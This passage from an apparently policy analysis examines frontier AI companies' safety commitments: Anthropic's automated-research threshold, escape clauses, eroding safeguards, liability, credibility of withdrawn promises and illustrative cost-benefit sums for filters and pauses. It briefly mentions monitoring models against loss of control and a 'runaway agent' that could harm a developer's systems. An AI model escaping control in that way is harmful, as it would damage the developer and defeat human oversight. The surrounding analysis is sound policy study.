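The two commitments that can require a delay concern "highly capable" models, which include any model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that two years of normal progress happen in one, and AI's own contribution plausibly accounts for much of the increase. If normal progress is a ninefold gain per year, a doubled pace means a gain of about 81 times in a year.

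On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's future.

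METR had already checked Anthropic's figures up to mid-July and calculated that the private version of the company's risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. Readers can't repeat the calculation because Anthropic withheld some of the data, including forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster.

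Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down. When Anthropic leads, it has a duty to delay only if there is also clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, which is hard to find when the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Its duty to match careful rivals ends if any competitor at that level can't show that it has contained the risk. A single rival that is both close and careless therefore removes both duties.

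As a result, the commitments bind Anthropic least when competition is closest, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic can still pause even when no clause requires it to, as it did in November.

### How standards erode

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which clauses that allow less protection could make the whole industry less safe. In one, a race to the bottom, a company drops a safeguard and the others follow because their policies let them, so the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone.

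Suppose three companies' filters stop 95%, 90% and 40% of attempts at misuse. If the two stronger companies match the weakest, all three stop 40%. A rule like OpenAI's, which requires a company to stay more protective than the rival, prevents an exact match, but a company could fall from 95% to 41% and still satisfy it. The main protection is OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition.

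The other danger is gradual: each company makes a reduction in its safeguards that adds little to the total risk, and nobody notices how the reductions add up. If five companies each made two reductions a year, and each reduction raised the industry's total risk by 3%, the total would be about 80% higher after two years, even though every company could truthfully say that its latest change had made little difference. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

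A company can guard against a race to the bottom by setting a minimum that it won't go below, whatever rivals do. Several companies could still drift down towards their minimums together. To catch this gradual erosion, someone has to compare each change with a fixed starting point, such as the industry's protection in a given year, and add up the changes across companies. No company has the information to do this for its rivals, so the job better suits a regulator or an evaluator who works with several developers.

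To keep standards from falling, European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one, a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB. Anthropic's commitment to match a rival's better safeguard is a weak version of the same idea. The commitment can only raise protection, so if Anthropic misjudges a rival, it wastes some money and effort but leaves its customers no less safe.

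### Liability for taking a safeguard away

A company that withdraws a safeguard may be easier to sue than one that never had it. The company acknowledged the risk by installing the safeguard, so it can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Its own records would also show that the safeguard worked and what it cost, which removes the common defence that it was impractical.

The company might reply that its decision made no difference, because an attacker could have used a rival's equally unprotected model. Williams and colleagues answer with an analogy. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway because the other owners provided no protection either. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

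The comparison fits best when several models contribute to the same injury, for instance when a harasser uses more than one to make fake intimate images of someone. It fits less well when an attacker uses one model but could have used another, because the unused model contributed nothing. Williams and colleagues call the liability a real risk in principle but did not do a full legal analysis.

Fear of liability could also lead companies to say less. A clause that requires a company to announce and explain a reduction in safeguards helps outsiders check the decision, but it also gives future claimants their best evidence. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer a framework that never promised the safeguard. A legislature that wants honest announcements might have to require them from every company.

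### What a withdrawn promise costs

Withdrawing a promise makes the next one harder to believe, even if the promise was a mistake. The argument over Anthropic's February 2026 change was mostly about how much credibility the company should lose, which depended on what it had promised.

Anthropic's first framework described a system that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Critics said people had relied on this commitment when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or how to approach regulation. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees told him that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses resisting the Sirens. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member used the same image to explain what the new,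 more flexible policy was meant to avoid.

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 Carnegie essay on if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, defended the change. He said he had always presented such policies in his writing as a path to regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses. The Carnegie essay did suggest one that would let a company stop complying if a developer outside the scheme came close to building more capable models. Karnofsky also said that he had expected the policies to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom.

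The documents support part of each side's case. As Karnofsky says, escape clauses were part of the idea early on, and Anthropic's first version contained one. But Anthropic didn't use an escape clause in 2026, since by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Instead, it rewrote the promise, which it had always been free to do. Critics reply that a promise its maker can rewrite at any time is not a commitment.

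Karnofsky's account is better evidence of what these policies' designers intended than of what employees told outsiders. What outsiders were told matters more for trust, because people judge a broken promise by what they understood it to mean.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, praises the company for announcing the change in advance but concludes that it broke promises people had relied on. The blogger expects this to make it harder for AI companies to coordinate with each other and with governments. That would hurt the whole field, because a rival that now offers to pause under certain conditions would be believed less than it would have been in 2023. He advises readers to treat the new policy as a plan that can change at any time.

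The dispute was still going on eight months later. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the dropped commitment in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. Amodei responded with a list of costly choices, including strict filtering of biological questions and the delayed release of Mythos, and thezvi accepts that they cost the company a good deal.

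A developer can win back some trust by making sacrifices, but this doesn't do everything a promise does. Anthropic's training delay in November showed that it was willing to stop without being obliged to. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Rivals and regulators learned of these decisions only afterwards, whereas they can plan around a promise in advance if they believe it.

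A company could make its next promise more believable by making it harder to withdraw. Anthropic's board must approve policy changes, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the changes no later than the day they take effect. A notice period of several months would give employees, regulators and rivals a chance to object or prepare. Requiring the Trust's consent would go further than consulting it.

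### A filter and a long pause in numbers

A filter and a long pause have very different values under the sum set out earlier. The numbers below are illustrative and measure harm in arbitrary units.

filter = 10 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 40 + 1 − 0.5 = 15.5

long pause = 20 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 100 + 2 − 10 = −4

The filter blocks 10 units of harm on the company's own model, but 70% of that harm happens anyway through other models, so the filter prevents 3 units. There is a 30% chance that rivals will install filters because of the company's example, which would prevent another 40 units. The filter also gains a little time and slightly reduces the company's lead.

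The long pause prevents more harm from the company's own models, but rivals would cause 90% of that harm anyway. A pause by the whole industry would be worth 100 units, but one company's example has only a 2% chance of causing one. The 10 units for the lost lead reflect the fear that a less careful company will take its place.

If no rival follows, the filter is still worth 3.5 units, but the value of the pause falls to −6. A company should therefore be willing to keep the filter even if its rivals don't adopt one, as long as it values the money spent and customers lost at less than 3.5 units. Even if the filter gained no time, its direct benefit would outweigh the lost lead as long as the switching share stayed below 95%.

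The pause becomes worthwhile once the chance that others follow exceeds 6%. Two people who put that chance at 2% and 10% will disagree about whether to pause, although both think rivals will almost certainly carry on. No one can measure such a small probability from the few cases that exist. The estimate of the lost lead matters as much. If the lost lead were 5 units instead of 10, the pause would be worth 1 unit even at a 2% chance.

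A company could instead promise to pause only if its main rivals pause too. It gives up almost nothing while they refuse. If they accept, nobody loses a lead, and the pause is worth 2 + 100 + 2, or 104. Even a 2% chance that they accept is worth about 2 units, compared with −4 for pausing alone. Pausing alone would do better only if it made rivals at least four times as likely to stop as the conditional promise does, which means a chance above roughly 8%.

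The weakness of conditional promises is that every company can make one and wait for the others. They work only if someone can establish that the condition holds and the companies then act at about the same time. That is a reason to name the rivals, the evidence that would count and the person who decides. Anthropic's current commitments name none of these.

A damaged reputation would also reduce the value of a company's filter. If rivals and regulators doubted that the company would keep the filter, the chance that they followed might fall from 30% to 15%, and the filter's value would fall from 15.5 to 9.5. Its direct value would not change, because the filter stops attackers whether or not others expect the company to keep it.

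### Dividing a safeguard in two

The sum suggests that a company should keep a safeguard on its own if it is worth having even when no rival adopts it. If a safeguard's value depends on rivals adopting it too, the company should make it conditional on their conduct.

Measures against loss of control mostly belong among the safeguards to keep alone, because a rival's unsafe model doesn't cancel the benefit of making one's own safer. These measures can be expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds a computing overhead of about 20%. That is close to the overhead of Anthropic's first filters. A company may still judge such measures worthwhile for its own protection, since its systems and staff are among the first things a runaway agent could harm.

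A short pause to repair a known weakness can also be worth taking alone. Suppose a six-week pause for better containment prevents 5 units of harm, and rivals would cause 10% of that harm instead, leaving a net reduction of 4.5. The developer loses lead worth 1 unit and gains time worth 0.5. Even if nobody follows, the pause is worth 4.5 + 0.5 − 1, or 4 units. The length and purpose of a pause therefore matter more than whether it is called a pause.

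Security for model weights is harder to classify. Google DeepMind argues that its security recommendations will work only if the entire field applies them, and a thief who wants a capable model can steal the least protected one. But a company also has a private reason to protect its weights, since a thief could otherwise obtain its most valuable product. On its own, Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Protection against the most capable governments costs far more and may need state help, so it is a better candidate for a shared rule.

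A company can adopt part of some safeguards alone and leave the rest until its rivals are bound too. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended, though he said the company might lengthen the wait over time. The short wait gives up little of the company's lead and tests whether the procedure works. The longer wait would use up much of a lead of a few months, so it is left until a rule binds everyone. Amodei describes such steps as the beginning of voluntary compliance with the law he proposes.

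A company may call the easier part its contribution and neglect the rest. Anthropic could reduce that risk by stating what would lead it to move from 14 days towards 60, such as a matching commitment from OpenAI and Google that evaluators had confirmed.

### Should a legal test count indirect benefits?

Britain's test of reasonable practicability weighs the cost of a precaution against risks from the employer's own activities. The benefit of setting an example is lower risk from other companies' activities, so an inspector applying the test today would probably not count that benefit.

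This can lead to a bad result if the test also accounts for switching. Suppose the illustrative filter costs the equivalent of 12 units. Its direct benefit after switching is only 3, so a company could argue that the cost, at four times the benefit, is grossly disproportionate. If its rivals argued the same, no company would install a filter, although everyone would be safer if they all did. Including the indirect benefit brings the total benefit to 15.5, which exceeds the cost, so the filter passes.

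But an inspector has no good way to check an estimate that rivals are 30% likely to follow. A company would also be paying for the effect its conduct might have on competitors it can't control. And if the test counted indirect benefits, it would in fairness have to count indirect harms too. A company told to pause could then claim that it would lose its lead to a reckless rival, and choose its own estimate of the damage.

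The simpler solution is to leave rivals out of the test. The inspector would then compare the filter's cost with the 10 units of harm that the company's own model would cause, without deducting the harm attackers might cause with rivals' models instead. A cost of 12 would not be grossly disproportionate. The asbestos analogy supports this approach, because a court that holds every mine owner liable does not let any of them use the others' neglect as a defence.

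A regulator writing a rule for a whole industry has less need to count how one company's safeguard influences its rivals. Once every company must install a filter, the harm prevented by rivals' filters already counts as a direct benefit of the rule, and adding that influence would count it twice. Attackers can still turn to foreign or open-weight models outside the rule, so the regulator would have to estimate how many would.

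Ignoring rivals' conduct works less well for a long pause. One country could require all its companies to stop, but developers abroad would not be bound, so a test that ignored them would leave out the main argument against stopping. Ministers should make this decision because they can weigh that argument and negotiate with other governments, while an inspector assessing one company's precautions can do neither.

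A company deciding for itself should count every effect of a safeguard, including the company's influence on others and the risk of losing its lead. It is asking where its effort would do the most good, not whether it may legally omit the safeguard, so an honest guess at the size of an effect is better than counting it as zero.

The EU has not fully settled which comparisons its rules allow. Williams and colleagues think the Code of Practice seems to let a company measure security risks against open models, but find it less clear whether a company may do the same for safety risks. If the European Commission allowed both comparisons, a company could cite a rival's weak filter as a reason to weaken its own.
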